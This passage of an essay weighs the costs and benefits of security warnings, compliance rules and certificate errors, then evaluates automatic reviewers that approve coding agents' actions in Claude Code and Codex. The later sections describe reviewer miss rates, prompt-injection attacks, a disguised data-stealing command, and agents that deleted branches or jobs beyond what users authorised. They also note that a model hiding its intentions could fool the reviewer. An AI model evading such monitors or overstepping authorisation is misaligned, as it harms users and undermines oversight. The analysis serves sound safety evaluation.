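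A second part of the experiment did use random assignment. Half of the downloads asked for administrator access, which gives a program wide control of the computer and triggers a permission prompt in newer versions of Windows. Christin and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people ran the two versions. Since administrator access lets a malicious program do more harm, someone weighing the risk should have been more reluctant to grant it. Habit explains the result better, although some participants had an older version of Windows without the prompt and others may have turned it off.

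The workers did consider the danger and looked for evidence about q. On web forums, they rated the task as legitimate because it paid on time and their antivirus software hadn't flagged the program. Both facts are weak evidence of safety, since a criminal can also pay promptly and antivirus software often misses new malware.

### The reasons people give

Fagan and Khan (2016), in *Why Do They Do What They Do?*, asked 290 people why they did or didn't follow four pieces of advice: install updates, use a password manager (a program that stores passwords), use two-factor login, and change passwords. Respondents rated the benefits, costs and risks of their own behaviour and of doing the opposite. Fagan (2017), in *Emotionally and Socially Aware Approaches to Understanding and Changing Users’ Cybersecurity Behavior*, gives detailed results for the first three.

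People who followed the advice and people who didn't each saw more benefits in their own choice than the other group did. Those who followed it also saw more risk in not following it. Their written reasons often resemble Herley's calculation. Of the 31 people who didn't use two-factor login, 15 mentioned convenience and 7 saw no risk in going without it. Of the 36 who did, 31 mentioned security.

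People can reason in the same way about password managers but start from opposite beliefs. Of the 41 users, 22 said that the program made them more secure, while 17 of the 38 non-users avoided it for security reasons. The risk may differ between individuals, but hardly enough to make both groups right. If these people are weighing costs and benefits, many of them have misjudged the risk.

People may also have made the choice first and found the reasons later. Fagan points to status quo bias, a preference for what one already does, which would lead people to rate their current behaviour favourably. A survey of people who have already chosen can't show whether a reason led to the choice or was found afterwards to justify it. *Asking for a Friend* (2018), which compares survey answers about software updates with records of real updates, notes that people also forget what they did, predict their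 own behaviour badly, and adapt their answers to the audience.

Fewer than 10% of the respondents' 215 written answers mentioned any effect on other people, and respondents consistently rated the effects on themselves as larger. These results fit the claim that ignoring a warning can be best for the individual much better than they fit the claim that it is best for everyone.

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018) questioned more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had responded to a real warning, so the answers depended less on memory. Users gave many reasons, which varied with the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. Still, asking people for a reason may prompt them to come up with one, and someone who clicked from habit may not realise it.

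### Telling calculation from habit

Experiments can separate the two explanations by changing the risk while keeping the message the same, or by repeating the message while keeping the risk the same. Someone who weighs costs and risks should respond only to the change in risk, and someone who has become habituated only to the repetition.

A fast click doesn't show whether someone has deliberately chosen to ignore a warning. A person who has good reason to think that a particular warning is always false may sensibly decide never to read it again, and will then click as quickly as someone who has stopped noticing it. The two can be told apart when they learn that the warning has become reliable, because a person who chose to ignore it should then start reading it again.

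Researchers also need to ask what people believe the odds are. Someone who clicks through because they think one warning in a million signals a real attack may be calculating correctly from a wrong number, and learning the right number should change their behaviour. If they believe that one in ten is real, and that an attack would do serious harm and be easy to spot, but still click through, better information about the odds won't help.

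*Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) varied repetition and money in an experiment with 1,236 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants saw messages that each asked whether to show some content. They were to accept if the University of Bonn had signed it and refuse if the signer was unknown. Before the first unsafe message, they saw 1, 3 or 20 safe ones. Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each safe message they accepted, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted an unsafe one.

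Compared with a single safe message, 20 safe messages raised the share of wrong choices by 16 percentage points, while three made no clear difference. The 2.5-cent bonus lowered the share of wrong choices by 12 points and the 10-cent bonus by 14.

The effect of repetition could partly reflect people calculating the odds, because the researchers also made unsafe messages rarer for people who had seen more safe ones. After a single safe message, about half of the later messages were unsafe, while after 20 it was about 1 in 20. Someone calculating the odds would be less attentive in the second case. But reading was still worthwhile when a full 50-cent bonus was at stake. With 1 message in 21 unsafe, checking each one saves about 2.4 cents on average, while two seconds of reading takes time worth about 0.3 cents at $4.97 an hour. Most people in the bonus groups with 20 safe messages never lost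 their money. Those who did usually lost it on the first unsafe message, as expected if they had stopped reading.

Some participants had to move the mouse across the line naming the signer before they could accept. This removed nearly all of the extra mistakes that people made after 20 safe messages, more likely because it made them look at the line again than because it made accepting slower than refusing. If people had refused out of convenience, the requirement should also have reduced mistakes after one or three safe messages, but it made little difference there. The task lasted only a few minutes and consisted entirely of answering such messages, so the size of the effects may be quite different in ordinary computer use.

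Real browsing data provides some evidence that people don't respond to security warnings purely out of habit. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) found that Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings, but consistently heeded them on sites they had not visited before. People acting only from habit would have treated familiar and unfamiliar sites alike. But familiarity is an imperfect guide to risk, since an attacker can infect a site that someone has used safely for years.

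Users of AI agents show signs of both habit and judgement. They refuse fewer requests as a long session goes on, but they refuse an agent's plans at a higher rate than its other requests. The fall in refusals could reflect either habit or judgement, because a user who has watched an agent behave well for an hour has some reason to think the next request is safe. The effect of repetition in the Bonn experiment is ambiguous for the same reason.

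## The argument that warnings waste a shared supply of attention

Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, put much of the blame for ignored warnings on whoever decides to show them. They argue that every false alarm or unnecessary question uses up attention that another message might need. Issuers don't bear the burden of that lost attention, so they ask for too much of it. Herley described the precautions that criminals force on everyone as an externality, and in Böhme and Grossklags's account, software companies and employers produce externalities too.

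### What a needless message costs

Böhme and Grossklags propose a "lump-of-attention" model, which draws on behavioural science and treats attention as a limited quantity that messages compete for.

Suppose someone can properly consider 20 messages a week, but 40 arrive, and they choose 20 at random. Once a year, one of the messages warns of a real danger that would cost them $500, and they always recognise the danger if they consider the message. They have a 50% chance of considering it, so they lose $250 a year on average. Now another company adds one pointless message a week. The chance falls to 20 in 41, and the average loss rises by $6.10 a year, or 12 cents for each added message. Dismissing the message takes perhaps two seconds, worth about a cent at $20 an hour. Nearly all the harm therefore comes from the higher chance of missing the real warning, and the company that sent the pointless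 message bears none of it.

The extra message lowers d in the decision rule q × d × L > c for everybody else's warnings. If only 15 messages a week had been arriving, its only effect would have been to take a cent's worth of the person's time.

One remedy Böhme and Grossklags discuss is a Pigovian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others. In the example, the tax would be 12 cents a message, and a company would interrupt people only when it expected to gain more than that. Nobody knows the right rate for real messages, and it isn't obvious who would collect the tax. A browser or operating system could more easily limit how many interruptions each program may show.

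### Whether one message really weakens another

Böhme and Grossklags's argument depends on the claim that unimportant messages make people worse at handling important ones. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* with 600 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, and after each picture they had to dismiss a box that reported their score. A single security message replaced the box after either the first picture or the fifteenth. Some of the security messages looked much like the score box, and others didn't.

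The percentages below are approximate, because they come from the odds in the researchers' statistical model.

| Security message | Similar to the score box? | Accepted after 1 picture | Accepted after 15 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Very | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser extension | Fairly | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros (small programs) | No | 13% | 8% |

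Fourteen harmless boxes made people much more likely to accept the location request, which they had never seen before. The result for the extension is weaker and could be due to chance. There was no clear change for the two messages that looked different.

This supports the claim that needless messages do harm elsewhere, but not that they drain a shared supply of attention. Vance and colleagues showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck in place of the security message, and people responded to it no faster after fifteen pictures than after one. If they had been tired of messages in general, they should have hurried past the duck too. They seem instead to have learned to dismiss anything that looked like the score box.

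A five-minute task can't show how people respond after a month of interruptions, and a duck may get anyone's attention. Still, the result suggests an easier remedy than a tax: making security warnings look different from everything else. This would work only while few other messages used the same design, because people would learn to dismiss it if every company adopted it for its own announcements.

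### The compliance budget

Employers have more reason than software companies to care about wasted attention, since they pay for their employees' time. But employers can also ask for more attention than their employees will give.

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees' decisions depended mainly on how complying would help or burden them and on what they believed the company would gain or lose. According to Beautement and colleagues, people comply up to a limit, their "compliance budget", and then stop. The researchers want companies to manage this budget like a financial one, by using it where compliance matters most.

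Suppose an employee will spend 20 minutes a week on security. The company has ten rules, each of which takes 4 minutes a week and prevents losses worth at least 6 minutes of work. Every rule passes Herley's test, but together they take 40 minutes, so the employee follows only five. They may well drop the most irritating rules rather than the least useful ones. If the company adds a rule that saves 6 minutes, and the employee drops one that saves 10 to make room for it, the company is 4 minutes worse off. Once the 20 minutes are used up, a new rule is worth adding only if it prevents more losses than whatever it displaces.

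Pelican Crossing's *Human factors* (2009), a commentary on the idea, gives the example of logging on to six machines with six passwords and having to change each password every month. Each change is quick, but there are 72 a year.

*“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) draws on 126 interviews and 1,256 survey responses from an energy company. In the interviews, 50% of employees said they shared passwords to give colleagues quick access, and 53% had carried sensitive data on their own unencrypted USB drives. The survey described a group that had to share restricted files before a deadline, when arranging access would take about a week. The most popular of the four options, picked by 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to the group's mailing list. The same people rated this the second riskiest option, so they were aware of the danger. Most of those who commented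 saw the consequences of missing the deadline as certain and severe, and a security breach as only a possibility.

Employees also broke the rules for reasons other than effort. Some couldn't comply because the company's encrypted drives were too small, and others wrongly believed that a Windows password protected the files on a stolen laptop.

The interviews also don't establish that there is a single budget. An employee who found each rule too much trouble on its own would break the same rules as one who had run out of patience. A company could distinguish the two by giving randomly chosen employees an unrelated extra demand and checking whether they followed the existing rules less than their colleagues did. The duck in the Batman experiment was a small test of this kind, and its results showed no sign of exhaustion. I'd therefore treat the budget as a useful reminder that small demands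 add up, not as a measured quantity.

The idea has influenced policy all the same. University College London's *Human-centred security policy* describes how research by Sasse's group fed into British government guidance on passwords. One of the group's proposals was to allow ten attempts at a password before locking an account, where many systems allowed three. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cited Sasse's calculation that the old password rules were equivalent to memorising a new 600-digit number every month. (The university wrote this account to demonstrate the value of its research, though it quotes the agency in support.)

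### Blocking some connections and repairing others

In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) drew a similar conclusion about certificate warnings from a laboratory study. They designed new warnings that worked better than the existing ones, but far too many participants still behaved dangerously. They recommended that browsers show as few certificate warnings as possible, by blocking unsafe connections outright and not warning in harmless situations.

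Blocking takes no attention and doesn't depend on the user's judgement, but every false alarm keeps someone from a safe site. Suppose a lost visit costs the user $1, an attack costs $500, and a warning takes 5.6 cents' worth of time and stops half of the attacks. Blocking is then better than warning if more than about 1 in 270 alarms is real. If the visit is worth $20, perhaps because a tax return is due that day, the threshold rises to about 1 in 14, but the browser can't detect how much a visit is worth.

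Browsers do in fact block some connections that are perfectly safe. A website can instruct browsers to accept only secure connections to it, and the user then has no way past a certificate error. In slides on Chrome's warnings, Felt and colleagues attribute 20% of the errors on such sites to the user's own clock being wrong. (Certificates are valid only between certain dates, so a computer with the wrong date may reject a good one.)

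Removing the causes of false alarms avoids this difficulty. Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) set out to do this for Chrome in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*. They collected 361 million error reports from volunteers between April 2016 and March 2017, examined more than 2,000 by hand, and wrote rules that assigned a cause to 62.8% of the full set.

Half of the errors with a known cause came from badly configured websites. The rest came from users' devices or from networks, such as those in hotels and schools. Acer and colleagues then examined 100 of the unexplained reports and found 37 website errors, 51 device or network errors and 12 they couldn't explain. If that small sample is typical, websites caused about 45% of all the errors, and devices and networks about 51%.

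The researchers built four main fixes:

| Cause of the error | How common it was | What Chrome now does | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device's clock is wrong | 33.5% of errors on Windows | Checks the time online and tells the user to correct the clock | Chrome recognised 96% of these errors, up from 68% |
| The website leaves out a certificate that links its own to a trusted authority | 35.8% of errors on Android | Downloads the missing certificate | These fell to 3.0% of Android errors by August 2017 |
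| A hotel, airport or office network is waiting for the user to log in | 0.9% to 5.5%, depending on the system | Compares the certificate with a list of known login pages and asks the user to log in | In trials, the list promised nearly to double the number recognised |
| The certificate covers example.com but the user typed www.example.com, or the reverse | A small share of errors involving the wrong name | Takes the user to the address that the certificate covers | Resolved 1.8% of errors involving the wrong name |

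Acer and colleagues expected these changes to replace about 25% of Chrome's certificate warnings. Some of the replacements still interrupt people, but they explain what to do. When Chrome showed the special page about the clock, 53% of users corrected it, compared with 3.9% of users with wrong clocks who saw the ordinary warning. This comparison somewhat overstates the new page's effect, because Chrome then detected mainly large clock errors, which people have more reason to correct. The page also has no link to continue to the site, because an attacker might imitate a clock error to get a less frightening message.

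Other people's mistakes caused many of the warnings. In 2015, a bug in the antivirus program Avast produced an estimated 1.5 million certificate warnings a week. Affected users saw one on every secure site they visited. Acer and colleagues reported the bug, and Avast fixed it. Governments ran 65 of the 100 websites whose errors produced the most reports. The researchers contacted three of those governments, and the United States repaired several dozen sites. Errors on government sites are especially harmful because they teach people to click through warnings on sites where they pay their taxes.

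Removing a quarter of all warnings, all of them false, raises the true-alarm share q by a third, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 750. Starting from 1 in 1,000, Chrome would have to eliminate 998 of every 999 false warnings for half of the remaining warnings to be real. The fixes therefore save people a lot of time but give them little more reason to believe the warnings that remain.

### How common certificate warnings are

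Acer and colleagues say they can't release Google's overall rate, and cite an earlier estimate by Akhawe and other researchers. That study monitored ten American research, government and university networks and found a false warning rate of 1.54%. At that rate, someone who made only ten secure connections a day would see several false warnings a month.

Other figures in the same paper suggest a much lower number. Acer and colleagues put false warnings at hundreds of millions a month and Chrome's active users at more than two billion. Even 900 million a month would be less than one warning per user every two months. The earlier researchers had to infer from network traffic what a browser would have done, which may explain much of the difference. The rate also varies a lot between users, since someone whose clock is wrong may see a warning on site after site.

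Recent figures measure other things. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports 283,317 domains with a broken certificate in March 2026, but this doesn't show how often people see warnings, because one popular site can cause more of them than thousands of abandoned ones. Google (2025) found in a trial that 95% of users would see fewer than three warnings a week, but this was for Chrome's newer warning about sites with no encryption.

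If certificate warnings are this rare, they can't use up much attention by themselves. Vance and colleagues cite a study of 40,191 Android users who received an average of 26 notifications a day. People may be learning to dismiss messages mostly from such notifications, in which case browser makers can solve only a small part of the problem.

Google rations its newer warning. According to Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025), Chrome shows it only for unencrypted public sites that the user hasn't visited before or visits rarely. Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits so that they could switch to encryption before the warnings began. But a regular visitor to an unencrypted site gets no warning if someone tampers with it.

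Not every warning should be rationed, either. Akhawe and Felt found that Firefox users continued past only a tenth of malware and phishing warnings. These warnings are rarely false alarms, so showing fewer of them would mostly remove real protection.

### Why issuers still prefer to warn

One objection to asking companies for restraint is that showing too many warnings may be rational for them. A company hears few complaints about a million needless warnings, but it gets the blame if it fails to warn users before a disaster.

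Suppose one in a million uses of a program costs the user $5,000, and the company would lose $50,000 to legal costs and bad publicity if it had given no warning. Each warning is then worth 5 cents to the company and costs it almost nothing to show. If a million users each spend ten seconds on the warning, they use about $56,000 worth of time to prevent at most one $5,000 loss.

The company may benefit even if nobody reads the warning, because it can say afterwards that the user chose to continue. Its benefit therefore hardly depends on the catch rate d, which matters so much to the user.

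Employers have similar incentives. Kirlappos and colleagues describe companies that keep adding security rules in response to regulators, auditors and past failures, while managers go on rewarding productivity. One company publicly declared that breaking any of its main security rules was grounds for instant dismissal, but enforcing this would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month.

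I think the objection is right about incentives, but it supports Böhme and Grossklags's case for changing them. It rules out relying on companies to hold back voluntarily when they gain nothing by it.

Chrome's developers had something to gain from reducing false warnings. Acer and colleagues complain that these warnings frustrate users, discourage websites from adopting encryption and make people less attentive to Chrome's other warnings. A browser maker with two billion users suffers some of the harm from its own false alarms, whereas a small company that interrupts each user once a year suffers almost none.

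The best of Chrome's fixes also avoid the risk of blame. When Chrome downloads a missing certificate, it can complete the security check and has no danger left to warn about. That isn't possible for every error. Many schools and employers inspect their users' encrypted traffic, which causes certificate errors on devices that aren't set up to allow it. Acer and colleagues could recognise many of these cases but were unsure what Chrome should do, beyond perhaps telling the user to contact the network's administrator.

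## The case for handing routine approvals to an automatic reviewer

Chrome's developers removed some needless warnings by having the browser do more of the checking. The makers of coding agents have started to do the same with approval requests. An automatic reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks the actions an agent proposes, now answers most of the requests that used to go to the user. The argument for this is that asking a person about every command fails Herley's test, because the time it takes outweighs the harm it prevents.

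### What manual approval costs

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers who approve commands by hand make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Suppose a developer gets 100 requests a day and considers each for 10 seconds. Over 230 working days that takes 64 hours, worth about $1,280 at $20 an hour. If the developer recognises half of the dangerous commands, reviewing them is worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise do more than about $2,560 of damage a year. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6%. At that rate, the damage would have to exceed about $9,400. An agent that edits a hobby project almost certainly wouldn't do that much damage.

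Ten seconds also covers only the time spent reading the request. The agent then waits until the user answers, which may take hours. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests (proposed changes to the code). A single approval request at 10:05 could have stopped it for the night. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode, its version of automatic review, produce about 25% more pull requests. But those users chose auto mode, so they may already have differed from other users, and more pull requests don't always mean more useful work.

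Many users have found their own ways to avoid the requests. The 93% in the table comes from Anthropic's March 2026 account, and the rest comes from its August announcement.

| Behaviour of Claude Code users | Share |
|---|---|
| Single requests approved, March account | 93% |
| Single requests approved, August account | 97% |
| Single requests rejected, August account | 3% |
| Plans rejected | 39% |
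| Active command-line users who have written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who have bypassed all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with checks bypassed | 25% |

The high approval rates are ambiguous, but the rejected plans show that users do refuse some requests. A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, so the user can judge whether it is what they wanted. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap between 39% and 3% isn't purely a difference in attention to danger.

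The figures on rules are more worrying. Some users (5%, according to Anthropic) allow every shell command, and many more (43%) allow every command that starts a Python or Node program. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because such a program can delete files or send them anywhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or of those who have written a rule. The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

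OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed all commands beginning with "python". One person set up a rule that let the agent start another copy of itself with every check turned off.

For these users, the catch rate d is zero for every command their rules let through. An automatic reviewer would therefore be an improvement if it caught some of the dangerous commands, even if it caught fewer than a careful person would.

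### How auto mode handles a command

Anthropic's documentation gives a fixed order in which Claude Code deals with each action in auto mode:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or force an approval request. A narrow rule that allows `npm test` still works. Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow any program at all.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, since the user can undo edits with version control. Some files are exceptions, such as those that run whenever a terminal opens.
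3. It sends almost everything else to the automatic reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's actions (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also withholds command results and web pages, because an attacker could hide instructions in them (prompt injection). A separate check scans that material and warns the agent if it seems to contain an attack.

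Withholding search results from the reviewer can make it block legitimate actions. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Without the search results, a reviewer can't check whose job it is, so it has to block the deletion even when the agent has found the right one.

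The review has two stages. In the first, the model quickly approves or blocks the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the model reasons through it in the second stage before deciding again. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

Approval should depend mainly on whether the user authorised the particular action. In one case, an agent deleted remote branches after the user asked it to "clean up old branches". Auto mode should let the agent list the branches but block the deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the user had named those remote branches and asked the agent to delete them, the reviewer could have allowed it.

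By default, the reviewer blocks a long list of actions, including:

- downloading a program from the internet and running it straight away
- sending sensitive data outside the project
- deploying software to production or changing a production database
- permanently destroying files that existed before the session
- disabling a test that guards a security feature

The reviewer will usually approve one of these if the user specifically asks for it. The main exception is sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve that, so users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

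Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks attempts to upload the code until the user lifts the ban. But Anthropic warns that this instruction, unlike a written rule, may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

### When the user gets the decision back

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. The user can also open a list of blocked actions and let the agent retry one.

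Some actions go to the user instead of the automatic reviewer. If the agent tries to delete something as important as the user's home folder, Claude Code normally prompts the user in the terminal and blocks the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. It also prompts the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project.

Under manual approval, a request that goes unanswered at night leaves the agent waiting until morning. The countdown prevents that wait without letting the dangerous command run.

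### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's Codex asks for approval mainly when it needs to go beyond its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second Codex agent handles these requests and the sandbox's limits stay the same.

This reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's does. Its transcript includes the agent's visible messages and the results of relevant commands, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It is therefore more likely to find out whose job the agent is about to cancel, but text written by an attacker can also reach it.

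When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must find a substantially safer method or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

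| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Automatic review interrupted people three times, compared with the 720 interruptions manual approval would have caused. Much of the convenience came from the sandbox, since 93% of the actions needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%, which is a higher rate than Claude Code's users. The table doesn't show whether any of the approved actions were dangerous, or whether the seven refused ones were.

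### How often the reviewers are wrong

Both companies tested their reviewers on actions they already considered dangerous. The results below aren't a ranking, because the tests were different.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
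| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |

The 17% is the most informative figure because it comes from real work, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

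In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic has since used some of the successful ones to improve the reviewer. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%, and the reviewer also got better at catching attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen.

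In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the March version of the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. Its first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, but it would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions. Anthropic added the second stage to block far fewer harmless actions, and accepted that the reviewer would miss more dangerous ones.

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks could be false alarms. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous and the reviewer catches 83% of them, only about 1 block in 49 is right. A person who received such unreliable warnings would soon learn to ignore them. Here the agent receives them instead, and after a false alarm it usually only has to try again. This is the strongest part of the case for automatic review, because it means the reviewer can raise many false alarms without doing much harm.

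A block is also weak evidence of danger. At Gusto, a company that makes business software, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at the March rate of needless blocks, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one, so needless blocks alone could explain Gusto's figure.

### When a careful person does better

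The decision rule gives the point at which manual approval is still worth the time. Suppose that 1 action in 100,000 is dangerous, that considering each one costs 5.6 cents and that the reviewer catches 83% of the dangers. A person who never missed one would catch the other 17% as well. That extra protection pays for the person's time only if a dangerous action would cause a loss of more than about $33,000:

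$0.056 / (0.00001 × 0.17) ≈ $33,000

Without an automatic reviewer, the threshold was about $5,600. A person who catches less than 83% of the dangers does worse than the automatic reviewer, however large the loss is.

A person and an automatic reviewer may miss different problems, so having both check a request can be safer than relying on either alone. This takes as much of the person's time as manual approval, so it makes sense mainly for actions that could do serious damage.

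### The change of default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as an optional preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. Within eight months it was the normal way to start a session:

- **7 August:** Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.
- **14 August:** The change took effect for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. It remained optional for large organisations and for people who use Claude Code through cloud providers.
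- **By 28 September:** Version 2.1.283 had extended it to interactive terminal sessions on every plan and provider. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, was already describing auto mode as the default since that version.
- **22 October:** Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team users.

People who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code showed some of them a one-time prompt offering to switch. Anthropic kept manual approval as the default for organisations with special settings for American health-privacy law. Everyone else who wants to approve each command now has to turn on manual approval.

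### Harm in real sessions

To support the change, Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm an action did, from 0 (easily undone) to 10 (permanent harm to a whole company), and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Deleting rows from a production database scored 7 for severity. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that auto mode had the lower share at every severity level it tested.

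This is better evidence than an artificial test in one respect, because the work and the harm were real. But the comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

The percentages describe flagged sessions only. Suppose Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of those in auto mode. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, they would flag 1,000 manual ones, 63 of them with serious harm, and 3,000 auto-mode ones, 72 of them with serious harm. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions overall despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode. (On the other hand, auto mode probably has longer sessions, with more chances for something to go wrong. A comparison per action could make it look better still.)

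Users also chose their own mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto whom Vorwerck interviewed, normally uses auto mode but turns it off for work on production systems and checks each step himself. If many people do the same, the most dangerous work ends up in manual sessions, and more serious harm will occur there even if manual approval is safer. The accounts that share their data may also be unusual, since companies with valuable systems to protect have more reason not to share.

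The automatic reviewer's typical mistake is to treat a vague remark as permission. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will record the harmful actions that the reviewer let through as requested by the user, and leave them out of auto mode's 2.4%.

Anthropic was also judging its own product, and it benefits when people let its agents run for longer. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want the number of sessions and the grading instructions, which the announcement leaves out. Anthropic could have run a much stronger test by switching a random half of its users to auto mode in August and comparing all the serious harm in the two groups a month later.

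The result is evidence that auto mode would not lead to far more disasters than manual approval, but it is only weak evidence that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

### A reviewer that sometimes misses

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to click "OK". He objects that it still lets some dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer missed 11% of them.

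Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Attackers deliberately look for the reviewer's weaknesses and can try again when they fail. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed about 20% of the time. Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row is partly a defence against repeated attempts.

Anthropic answers the worry with a test it paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run. The company tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attempts succeeded. But when Anthropic's latest models ran with all checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average. The models resisted nearly every attack without the checks, so the test shows very little about what the reviewer adds.

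The Codex results are more useful on that point. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% under Auto-review. The reviewer seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly after the test. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks developed against the newer models might succeed more often.

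Willison wants more independent confirmation and offers an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. In his example, the instructions for a software package tell the agent to run a small program before the tests, supposedly to fetch some files. The program actually steals data, but the command that runs it looks ordinary and doesn't reveal what the program will do.

A person who saw the same command in an approval request would have little more information to judge it by. The example is therefore a reason not to rely on any check of individual commands, whether by a person or a model. Willison concludes that agents should run without access to data or tools that could do harm.

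Both companies acknowledge that their reviewers have limits. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They add that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

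An automatic reviewer can miss a harmful request, but so can a person approving requests manually. This risk rules out automatic review only where a single miss would be intolerable, and the solution in those cases is to keep the agent away from the system or add more checks.

### Keeping people for production changes

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, it said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of such infrastructure, and conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

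One reason to have a person review some actions is the size of the possible loss. Another is that the automatic reviewer mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, not whether the action is a good idea. If a user tells Claude to run a particular change on the production database, the reviewer can allow it. A mistake in the change may then go unnoticed unless a person reads it.

Users can follow this advice and still use auto mode. Anthropic explains how to write a rule that forces an approval request for chosen commands, such as `git push`, while the reviewer handles the rest. The rule matches the command only as written, so a push with extra options before the word "push" can fail to trigger it. A script that inspects the whole command is more reliable.

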